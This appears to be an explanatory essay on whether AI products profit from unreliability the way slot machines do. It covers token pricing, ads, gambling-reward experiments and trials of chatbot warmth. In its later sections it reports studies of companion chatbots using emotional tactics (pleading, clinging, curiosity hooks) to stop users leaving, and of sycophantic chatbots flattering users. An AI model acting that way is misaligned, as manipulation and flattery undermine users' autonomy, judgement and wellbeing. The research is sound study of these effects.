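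GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, did the same with its Copilot assistant on June 1, 2026. Under the old system, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and GitHub (2026) says it had absorbed much of the rising cost. It expects the new system to reduce "the need to gate heavy users". That fits the formula, since a seller that earns a margin on each token has little reason to ration them. Every paid plan now includes credits equal to its price, so $10 a month buys $10 of use. Until those credits run out, an extra prompt earns GitHub nothing. Customers who use up their credits can no longer carry on with a cheaper model, so they must buy more or stop.

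OpenAI switched Codex to token-based prices in April 2026 and extended them that month to existing business and education plans that use credits, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise*. Anthropic has gone further with large companies. It charges an annual fee per person that covers access but no use, and charges for every token on top, according to its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* Older contracts with a usage allowance end at their next renewal. Braithwaite's premise was only partly true when he wrote, but it has become truer since.

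The unit of payment has changed, though. Cursor and GitHub used to count requests, the closest equivalent to pulling a slot machine's handle, but both stopped because a single request could now start hours of work. A seller that charges by the token earns money on everything the agent does during those hours, including failed attempts that the user never sees. It also earns more from longer answers. In the model in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), the price per token is constant, so an answer twice as long brings in twice as much revenue.

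Trying again in the same conversation also costs more each time. Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request, so the usage for a one-line question in a session that has been open all day includes all the earlier text. Caching makes that text cheap to reread, but a fourth attempt still brings in more revenue than an identical first one.

Spending per programmer has risen. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day and $50 to $60 a month. Anthropic's current figures for business customers are $13 per active day and $150 to $250 a month. If only P mattered, better agents would have reduced the bill, since each task would take fewer tries. More likely, people gave the agents more and longer tasks as the agents improved, in which case Anthropic earned more by raising P than it could have by keeping P low.

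Anthropic also tells customers how to spend less. Its documentation advises them to clear the conversation between tasks, choose a cheaper model for routine work, write specific prompts and stop the agent as soon as it goes wrong. The feature that runs several agents as a team, which can use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session, is off by default. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* recommends giving most of a task to a small model and calling a large one only at key moments. Publishing this advice would make little sense if Anthropic were trying to maximise its income from each task, but it could help the company keep customers, or conserve computing power if that is scarce.

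### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the ad business's earnings at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries.

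Advertising makes r positive for users who pay nothing, but it is still small. When OpenAI announced the $1 billion, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so the average was less than 2 cents per user per week. At the illustrative cost of 2 cents per prompt, that would pay for about one prompt a week. This is a rough estimate, because the average includes subscribers and others who never see an ad, and a short question to a small model probably costs less than 2 cents. It suggests that many free prompts may still lose money, though this could change as ad sales grow.

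Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company evidently wants to limit messages that have no ad beside them.

Whether ads reward long conversations depends on what advertisers pay for. Most campaigns now either bid per click or optimise their bids for an outcome, such as a purchase, so a two-minute exchange about which tent to buy could earn more than an evening of talk about a divorce. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as mental health. However, more conversations still mean more chances of a click.

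OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers and says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Testing the second claim would require OpenAI's records of what it measures internally. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions the first claim, asking how users could trust a model's accuracy if its maker trained it to bring in advertising money. OpenAI says it does not do this, and the objection is about what the incentive may lead to later.

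Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. The argument is sound, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it. The announcement also claims that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Whether or not this is true of the model, Anthropic bills large customers for every token, so the company also has an incentive to get people to use Claude more.

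### Company seats and payment by result

When an employer pays, the person who writes the prompts may never see the bill. OpenAI's credit-based Enterprise plans have no default limit on spending beyond the credits a company has bought, according to *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. Unless an administrator sets a limit, people can keep working when the credits run out, and OpenAI may bill the company for the excess.

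Anthropic gives administrators a page headed "Blocked by a spend limit", which counts the "member-days lost" each month and identifies places where the most engaged users "may need more headroom". A manager could use it to confirm that the limits are working, but the label describes every blocked day as a loss. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide*, however, warns that giving everyone Claude Code on the first day is the fastest way to run up unexpected use, and recommends limits for each group and user.

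*The Slot Machine That Codes*, from Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of autonomous agents, describes an extreme case of someone else paying. The developer Peter Steinberger and two colleagues ran about a hundred agents for a month and used $1.3 million in tokens, which OpenAI paid for. They made 7.6 million requests, at about 17 cents each. Without a faster and more expensive mode, the bill would have been around $300,000. The newsletter objects that people in his position advise readers to let agents run freely, when those readers would have to pay for the failures themselves.

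Payment by result would make the seller pay for those failures. In the earlier table, a seller that charges 10 cents per solved task earns 6 cents when P is 1/2 and only 2 cents when P is 1/4, so it profits from solving tasks in fewer attempts. Below P = 1/5 it loses money, and it would have to refuse hard tasks or charge more for them. None of the coding plans from GitHub, Cursor, Anthropic or OpenAI works this way. One obstacle is that somebody has to decide when a task is solved. The seller would want a looser definition than the customer would, and they would often disagree about agents that pass most of the tests without finishing the job.

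Advertisers who bid for outcomes already have a version of this arrangement with OpenAI. The person asking the question does not.

### Switching, audits and reputation

The most obvious objection to Braithwaite is that customers can leave. On 100 tasks at the metered price in the table, the seller earns $6 at P = 1/2 and $12 at P = 1/4, if the customer brings every task and keeps prompting until each one is solved. If more than half of the tasks go to a rival, the less reliable seller earns less than $6. People also give up, and if they stop after three failures, lowering P from 1/2 to 1/4 raises the seller's profit per task by about a third instead of doubling it. Losing a quarter of the tasks is then enough to cancel the gain.

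Customers have a strong reason to look for a better tool, because their time is worth far more than the price of a prompt. In Glyph's example, a failed try takes the customer 11 minutes and earns the seller 3 cents. Unlike a slot machine maker, the seller could offer a deal that benefits both sides by charging more for a more reliable tool. If the seller doubled P from 1/4 to 1/2 and tripled its price to 15 cents a prompt, the customer would pay 30 cents per solved task instead of 20 but save 22 minutes, and the seller would earn 26 cents instead of 12.

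This reply depends on customers being able to tell which tool has the higher P. People who mainly remember the successes won't know, and the leading models may do about equally badly on the hardest tasks. Contracts also slow switching. Companies on Anthropic's self-serve Enterprise plan can't remove seats until the year ends, and OpenAI's credits are generally non-refundable. Many employees can't choose their tool.

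Employers can also check their spending, since both companies offer reports of use and spending. A manager who sees one team's bill triple can ask why. But a bill lists tokens, so an employer can work out the cost of a solved task only if it also records which tasks were solved. An employer that sets targets for AI use has even less reason to question heavy use.

The token count itself may need checking. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the customer can't see which split the system produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* shows that a provider could therefore earn more by reporting a split with more tokens than the real one. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party can act against the other's interest because the other can't observe it. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test for such overcounting. In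 experiments with open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, the test caught a simulated dishonest provider after at most about 70 outputs, while keeping the chance of accusing an honest one below 5 percent. An incentive to overcount doesn't show that any company does it, and the test would not catch a provider that counts honestly but gives longer answers than needed.

Reputation restrains companies most when customers can see the problem. Many Cursor users did not realise that "unlimited" use in the new Pro plan applied only when the software chose the model. Within three weeks the company had apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges. Customers are unlikely to get an apology for a small drop in reliability, because it produces no surprise bill.

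Subscription limits are also hard to see. Plans show a meter from 0 to 100 percent, and companies can change what fills it without telling anyone, as Megalaa and colleagues point out. SemiAnalysis measures the limits by sending controlled requests and watching how far the meter moves, which few customers would do. In November 2026 OpenAI told Codex users by email that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its newest models, so they would now reach their limits sooner at the same price. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, notes that the email gave no figures. The error had favoured customers, but they could not see how large it was, and an error favouring the company would have been just as hard for them to measure.

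## Laboratory experiments on gambling and unpredictable reward

A seller that charges by the prompt profits from failures only if customers try again. Critics of AI products say that unpredictable results keep people trying, an idea that comes from experiments on animals and gamblers. These experiments show that irregular reward can make behaviour slow to stop. The reason is less clear, and some popular beliefs about slot machines rest on results that other researchers could not repeat.

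### Reward schedules in animals

Around 1930, B. F. Skinner stopped giving his rats food for every response and gave it to them once a minute instead. The rats began responding in a new and very regular pattern. Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) grew out of this work. They mainly measured response rate, the number of presses or pecks per unit of time. They varied whether food depended on the number of responses or the passage of time, and whether the requirement was fixed or variable. Skinner later wrote (*Cumulative Record*, Chapter 10, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022) that the variable-ratio schedule, which requires a varying number of responses, is the heart of all gambling systems, and that a confirmed gambler works at a very high rate for a slight net reward.

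When an experimenter withdraws the reward, the behaviour eventually dies out, which psychologists call extinction. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) trained hungry pigeons to peck at a white circle, first with food for every peck and later with food for one peck in five, at random. After fifteen 90-minute sessions at that rate, the food stopped. Over the next five sessions the birds pecked an average of 573 to 784 times each, depending on the version of the test. No comparison group got food for every peck throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the persistence came from irregular reward.

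*Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction* (Zack, St. George and Clark, 2020) describes experiments in which rats earned saccharin by poking their noses into a hole. Some rats got it after a fixed number of pokes and others after a variable number. Rats on the variable schedule later made riskier choices in a gambling task designed for rats. After the same training, rats on the variable schedule also gave themselves more amphetamine, and the drug released more dopamine (a chemical messenger involved in learning about reward) in their brains.

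A brain-scan study of healthy volunteers isolated unpredictability in a similar way. People won on every fourth trial in one condition, and just as often but unpredictably in the other. Only the unpredictable wins released significantly more dopamine than a task without rewards. Evidence from animals is mixed. In one experiment, predictable and unpredictable electrical brain stimulation released the same amount of dopamine. Work with rats in a maze initially suggested that closeness to the food mattered more than uncertainty about getting it, but a later experiment with the same maze found a dopamine signal that grew with uncertainty.

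### Persistence on a simulated slot machine

*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) reports an experiment with 122 people at the University of Nottingham. Their simulated machine paid out on 70 percent of spins for some players and 30 percent for others, with a wait of either 3 or 10 seconds between spins. On every turn the player could gamble or skip. A losing spin cost 3 pence and a win paid 20 pence on average. Once a player had £10, the machine stopped paying out, without warning, for the last 50 turns.

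The simpler of their two main statistical models gives these averages for the number of times people still gambled in those 50 turns:

| Chance of a win before the payouts stopped | 3-second wait | 10-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19 | 26 |
| 70% | 8 | 6 |

After the wins stopped, players who had won 30% of the time gambled two to four times as much as players who had won 70% of the time. Unpredictability does not explain the difference, because the two machines were equally unpredictable. The less common result came up 30% of the time on each, as a win on one machine and a loss on the other.

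A better explanation is that when a machine usually loses, it is harder to tell from a losing streak that the machine has changed. The chance of losing five spins in a row is about 1 in 6 at a 30 percent win rate and about 1 in 400 at 70 percent, so the players who had won more often had good reason to notice sooner. They had also practised less, since at those stakes and prizes the 30 percent group needed more than three times as many spins to reach £10. James and colleagues excluded three people who had stopped at about £10 on purpose, all from the group that persisted longest.

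Unreliability made players slower to give up once the game was no longer worth playing, but it did not make the game more attractive. While the machine was still paying, the people with the 70 percent machine gambled more often.

### Losses disguised as wins

Studies of losses disguised as wins fairly consistently find that players overestimate how often they have won. Barton and colleagues list five studies with this result, and in two of them the error depended on how many disguised losses players had seen. Winning sounds also increased the overestimates in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, in which people played blocks of 200 spins with the sound on or off. Most preferred the game with winning sounds.

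In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) played the same negative sound after disguised losses, which pay back less than the bet, as after ordinary losses. Gamblers tend to pause after a win before they start the next spin. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses.

Whether disguised losses keep people playing longer is less certain. In *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* (Graydon, Stange and Dixon, 2018), 32 students with slot machine experience chose among four games for 100 spins. Two games paid back 115 percent of the bets and two paid back 85 percent, and one game in each pair had disguised losses. The disguised losses influenced which game the students chose, but the difference in how long they persisted was not statistically significant. The test had only a 42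 percent chance of detecting an effect, so it can't rule one out.

In another study that Barton and colleagues review, 94 percent of players preferred games with many paylines. These games have more disguised losses but also more real wins, as the earlier comparison of a one-line and a twenty-line game showed.

### Near misses

Near misses are reputed to have the strongest effect of these features, but the evidence for them is among the weakest. Of the eleven studies of bodily arousal that Barton and colleagues reviewed, ten found that near misses increased skin conductance, a standard sign of arousal. Nine studies found that they increased people's motivation to play or to continue. The findings on behavior were more mixed. Three studies found that near misses lengthened play, and three found no effect on the number of gambles. One study found that near misses increased the size of the next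 bet, one found a decrease and one found no change.

Pisklak and colleagues examine two of the three studies that found longer play. In the better known, by Kassinove and Schare (2001), near misses appeared on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins, and then both wins and near misses stopped. The three groups then played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins. The 30 percent group thus played about four spins more than either of the others, and its results varied so much that a few very persistent players could account for the difference. Other researchers ran three similar experiments with slightly larger groups. Only one showed an effect of near-miss frequency, and in that experiment the most effective rate was 66 percent. Two attempts to repeat an older finding on near misses also produced no significant effect.

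In the other study, each win came immediately after a near miss. People had seen twelve near misses and nine wins, so a near miss meant a 75 percent chance of winning on the next spin, and it was reasonable to keep playing after one. Near misses on real slot machines don't predict wins, but a nearly correct computer program might be a sign that the next attempt will work, if its one remaining fault is easy to fix. The experiment may therefore apply more to programmers than to gamblers.

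Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. In one, 296 students played a simple game at 5 cents a turn, with a 40-cent win on one turn in five. After 300 turns the wins stopped and were replaced by either near misses or losses that looked less like wins. The 178 students who got that far persisted about equally in both groups. Pigeons also persisted about equally with or without near misses once their food stopped.

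In a third experiment, pigeons learned to peck eagerly at a coloured light that always came before food, but showing them the light more often did not make them persist longer once the food stopped. If even a reliable signal of food has no effect, this kind of test may be unable to detect an effect of near misses. That casts doubt on both the positive studies that used the test and the new negative results. Records of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino do not rely on this test, and they showed no effect of near misses on how long people played or how many bets they placed.

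The idea persists despite the criticism. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* repeats the 30 percent result without mentioning the failed replications. *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth*, a study of a mobile matching game, reports that near misses increased players' frustration and their urge to continue. This fits most slot machine research, in which near misses reliably affect feelings but have no consistent effect on how long people play.

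### Speed of play

Most experiments on gambling speed compare small groups on machines that differ by a few seconds a spin. Harris and Griffiths describe a Danish experiment with 15 pathological gamblers and 15 people without gambling problems. On a machine with a two-second cycle, nine of the pathological gamblers played until the experimenters stopped them, compared with one of the others. With a three-second cycle, the numbers were six and three, and the difference was no longer significant. The faster cycle seems to have affected some people far more than others, although in groups this small a few individuals could change the result.

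Among 43 players in Quebec without gambling problems, those who played at one spin every 5 seconds played more games than those at one every 15 seconds and underestimated how many they had played. They did not spend more time or money. In a test in gambling venues in New South Wales, 779 people used machines with a cycle of either 3.5 or 5 seconds. The cycle length made no significant difference to how long they played, how many bets they made or how much they lost. The researchers were watching, which may have made people more careful. In the same test, people using machines with a maximum bet of $1 played for less time and lost less.

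Slowing a game down can lengthen a session. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an online experiment in which 1,002 experienced gamblers played roulette at normal speed or at a limited pace. The slower group gambled less money but spent more time playing. The Nottingham players with the 30 percent machine also persisted more when they had to wait 10 seconds between spins.

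Speed may matter more for judgement than for persistence. According to Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self control even among non problem gamblers* (2020), people without gambling problems had less self-control when they played faster, though they felt in control throughout. If a similar effect exists with chatbots, asking users whether they feel in control would not reveal it.

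### Why unpredictability is not enough

Zack and colleagues consider uncertain reward the core of gambling's addictive power, but they also point out that much of daily life is uncertain and most daily activities are not addictive. In Chapter 4 of *About Behaviorism*, Skinner says that variable reward schedules also act on explorers, inventors, scientists and artists, whose hard work people attribute to dedication. If he was right, such a schedule can explain why someone works hard without making the work compulsive.

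Unpredictable rewards don't hold everyone's attention. In the experiment by Pisklak and colleagues, 118 of the 296 students left before the wins stopped, even though each turn earned an average of 3 cents until then and players could see their balance.

Gambling machines combine uncertain rewards with quick results. In experiments that Zack and colleagues describe, people were more likely to repeat a task, such as running a lap of a track, for an uncertain reward of 3 or 5 points than for a certain 5, but only when they learned the result immediately after each round. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* likewise argues that uncertainty usually needs other features, including quick resolution, to keep people engaged.

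Someone applying for jobs may also face long odds, but each application takes hours and the answer may take weeks. A job offer ends the search, whereas a slot machine win pays for more spins. An angler may wait all morning for a bite and has to stop when it gets dark. A scientist usually learns something from a failed experiment that helps with the next one, unlike a gambler who loses a spin.

Money at stake makes the next win more urgent. Zack and colleagues compare this urgency to hunger, since a signal of food attracts a hungry animal much more than one that has just eaten. A gambler with large debts needs a large win, and each further loss increases that need. The New South Wales results fit this, because a $1 betting limit shortened play and slower machines did not.

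Slot machines also add engineered cues and several kinds of uncertainty, since a player doesn't know whether the next spin will win, or how much. In an experiment on monkeys, dopamine cells were most active when both the chance and the size of a juice reward were as uncertain as possible. The Centre for Gambling Research at UBC, directed by the psychologist Luke Clark, lists sounds and lights, near misses, disguised losses and the illusion of control as other features that may amplify the effect of unpredictable reward. Few of the gambling experiments test these features one by one against a machine that has them all. They also measure extra spins in a single session, and no ethical experiment could show people becoming addicted over months.

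### What a test with AI would need

None of the experiments above used an AI tool, and Thomas argues by analogy when she applies disguised losses and dark flow to coding. Researchers could adapt the Nottingham design, but a convincing version would need several things:

1. The same chatbot or coding agent for everyone, with only its reliability varied at random between groups. The speed, interface and tasks would have to be identical.
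2. A group whose tool succeeds equally often but in a pattern that people can predict, as in the brain-scan study. Otherwise, the experiment would confuse unpredictable success with rare success.
3. The same number of prompts for every group before the tool stops working, so that no group has had more practice.
4. A real alternative, such as doing the task by hand, and a cost for each further prompt in the participant's own time or money.
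5. A count of the prompts people send after the tool has stopped succeeding, and a record of whether they choose to come back on later days.
6. People's own estimates, before each prompt, of the chance that it will work.

The last item would separate two kinds of persistence. In the earlier stopping example, the user should give up after three failures. A user who sends a fourth prompt because they still think it has an even chance of working has misjudged the odds, while one who sends it expecting it to fail, and who would rather be doing something else, is closer to compulsive use.

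Two more groups could get the same share of failed answers, plainly wrong in one group and nearly right in the other. This would test the AI equivalent of a near miss, as long as a nearly right answer did not make the next success more likely.

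## Controlled trials of what draws people back to chatbots

Researchers have run controlled trials of what makes people want to return to a chatbot, but they varied how the chatbot talks, not how often it succeeds. Some of these trials lasted for weeks, so they could track whether people's enjoyment of a product and their urge to return to it rise and fall together, which a single-session gambling experiment can't do.

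### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction treat liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the motivation to seek it out or keep it going, as separate processes. The two usually go together, as when someone goes back to a café they enjoy, but a smoker can still want cigarettes without enjoying them anymore.

People may use a chatbot heavily because they still enjoy it, or they may keep returning even as they enjoy it less, which is closer to compulsive use. To tell these apart, researchers have to repeatedly measure both enjoyment and the urge to return, because a rating at the end of one good conversation mostly measures enjoyment.

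### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest attempt to test what draws people back to chatbots. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran two trials between April and June 2025. Both used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta whose internal workings the researchers could alter.

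The researchers first collected pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one formal. The warm replies joked, expressed feelings, claimed personal experiences or showed an interest in the user. They used these pairs to train a steering vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the whole vector gave the warmest version and subtracting it gave the coldest. Three settings in between, including the unaltered model, made five versions in all. They chose steering over a simpler instruction to be friendly because a user can talk a model out of an instruction. In tests, requests to change style shifted the instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, and the steered ones by less than a quarter of a point.

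The larger trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and to use a model that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions a month later.

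Most of the results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure in the four-week trial | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference (0.2) |
| Feeling that it understood the user | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher |
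| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so people were tiring of warmth and getting used to formality at about the same rate. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and somewhat faster with warm models.

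Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that grows while liking fades. To see how common the pattern was in individuals, they fitted trends for each person's liking of the model and sadness at leaving it. Both rose in 45 percent of people and both fell in 18 percent, while in 14 percent liking rose and sadness fell. The remaining 23 percent showed the worrying combination of falling liking and rising sadness. About one more person fell into that group for every 23 who got a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who discussed emotions with a warm model instead of policy with a cold one. These groups depend only on the direction of each trend, so the 23 percent includes people whose feelings barely changed.

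The rise in sadness also has a less worrying explanation. It came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose both daily access to the model and a regular task that paid £12 an hour. Losing that income could explain part of the rise that all groups shared, but not why people with warm models were sadder than people with cold ones, because everyone was paid the same.

One measure recorded what participants did rather than how they said they felt. At the end, they learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the model only once. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials, and the warm and cold groups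 as a whole did not differ significantly.

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting, and people liked the warmest version less. The same team scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was a little less warm than the moderately warm setting.

After a month of talking to a warm model, people scored no better or worse on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. They felt slightly better right after talking to it, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, and relied on the model more, by 8.6 points. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had no effect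 on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

These results came from between about one hour forty minutes and three hours twenty minutes of assigned conversation spread over a month, an amount of time a slot machine player can spend in one evening. The participants were adults who had weekly information about the risks and a button for reporting harm. They couldn't choose how long or how often to talk, so the trial measured how they felt about stopping but gave them little chance to show that they couldn't stop, for example by talking to a companion app until four in the morning.

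### Minutes a day, and what they can prove

An earlier trial left people freer to decide how long they talked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chat mode and topic. People either typed, talked to a professional-sounding voice, or talked to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. They either chose their own topics, got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

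Average daily use differed between the groups:

| Assigned condition | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |
| Impersonal topics | 4.92 |
| Personal topics | 5.12 |
| Topics of the user's choice | 6.02 |

Participants were assigned to versions at random, so the versions must have caused most of these differences. The gap between text and voice is weak evidence of attraction, though, because listening to an answer takes longer than skimming it. The comparison between the two voices is fairer, and people spent 36 seconds a day longer with the expressive one. Letting people choose a topic added about a minute. Text users averaged less than the five minutes they had agreed to, so most of them were not eager to talk for longer.

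The trial is better known for finding that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. No one was assigned to long sessions, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot made people lonelier or lonely people talked to it more. One participant averaged 28 minutes a day and another averaged one minute, and they probably differed in many ways before the trial began.

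Fang and colleagues also compared the assigned groups while holding time spent constant. Voice users were then less lonely and less dependent than text users, though the largest coefficient was only 0.11, for dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. This adjustment weakens the protection that random assignment gives. If voice makes everyone talk for longer, a person who types for eight minutes a day is unusually keen for a text user, while a person who talks for eight minutes is less unusual for a voice user, so matching them on time compares different kinds of people. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (September 2026), a simulation study that reviews the trial, reported that it found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, only the link with heavier voluntary use. For loneliness and dependence, this is a safer reading than the 2025 comparisons.

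On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also saw slightly less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could have caused either change. A companion report on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that people who scored high on dependence and problematic use after the first week improved more with the engaging voice than with text. This is the opposite of what one would expect if an expressive manner were enough to hook vulnerable users.

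### Chatbots that object when the user says goodbye

Companion apps, unlike slot machines, can reply when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested these replies on six apps. They had a language model play the user, hold a short conversation with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used emotional tactics to try to keep the user, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5 percent and Replika at 31 percent. None of the replies did so on the sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app that belongs to a public benefit corporation.

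The count does not show that anyone at the companies wrote these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character in a romance may cling because that is part of the role. An experiment can measure the effect of the replies whether or not the companies intended them.

The researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person then had to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with one of six messages, five modelled on replies from the apps and one neutral. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these messages (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

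| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
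| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people significantly longer than the neutral farewell, but pleading had the smallest effect and made people much more inclined to quit. The researchers also asked people how they had felt when the reply arrived. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages but not for extra time. People wrote back to complain or to correct the chatbot, and then left. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after one of the five messages, 75 percent of the users said again that they were leaving. About 43 percent replied politely, and some of them reassured the chatbot.

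The hint worked instead by making people curious, and curiosity explained both the extra time and the extra messages. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test with 1,160 people, those who got the hint scored 15 to 18 points higher on a 100-point curiosity scale than those who got a neutral farewell, but reported no more enjoyment. In the terms used above, the hint increased wanting but not liking. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a bond between the user and the chatbot. People who read it were also no more inclined to quit the app than those who read the neutral message. A company that cared only about time spent would choose the hint over the plea.

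The extra time was a minute and a half at most, on a single occasion. None of these experiments measured whether people came back the next day, and the ratings suggest that some of the messages would have kept them away.

Besides resisting users' goodbyes, companion apps can make people feel less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. Participants were less lonely after each session than before it, and less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. This is consistent with the short lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues observed, which did not improve wellbeing over a month. People may return to a companion for brief relief without becoming less lonely in general.

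### Flattery and the wish to return

Flattery can work throughout a conversation, unlike a plea made when the user tries to leave. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans that tested the effects of a chatbot taking the user's side in a quarrel.

In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute that users of a Reddit forum had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In these live conversations, flattered participants rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than criticised participants did, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more, and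 rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 percent higher.

That last figure matters most for the slot machine comparison, and it has two weaknesses. First, people said they would return, but no one checked whether they did. Second, the unflattering chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. A person may prefer a flatterer to that without being especially drawn to flattery. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

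A follow-up by an overlapping team deals with the second weakness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with one that challenged the user and a neutral one. To make the neutral version, they ran the model a second time to strip any approving language from its first answer. In one of their five studies, 500 people had three short exchanges with each version, without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering version was picked by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

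Three exchanges give only a first impression, and warmth appealed most at that stage in Kirk and colleagues' British trial. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, including a group that used no chatbot. The rest had 12 conversations about personal problems in which they were considering something unwise. The flattered group felt better understood than the neutral group from the start, and the feeling grew faster over the three weeks. In the British trial, people using warm models had felt less understood from week to week. The two trials used different models and measured feeling understood at different intervals, so they don't show whether flattery keeps its appeal longer than warmth does.

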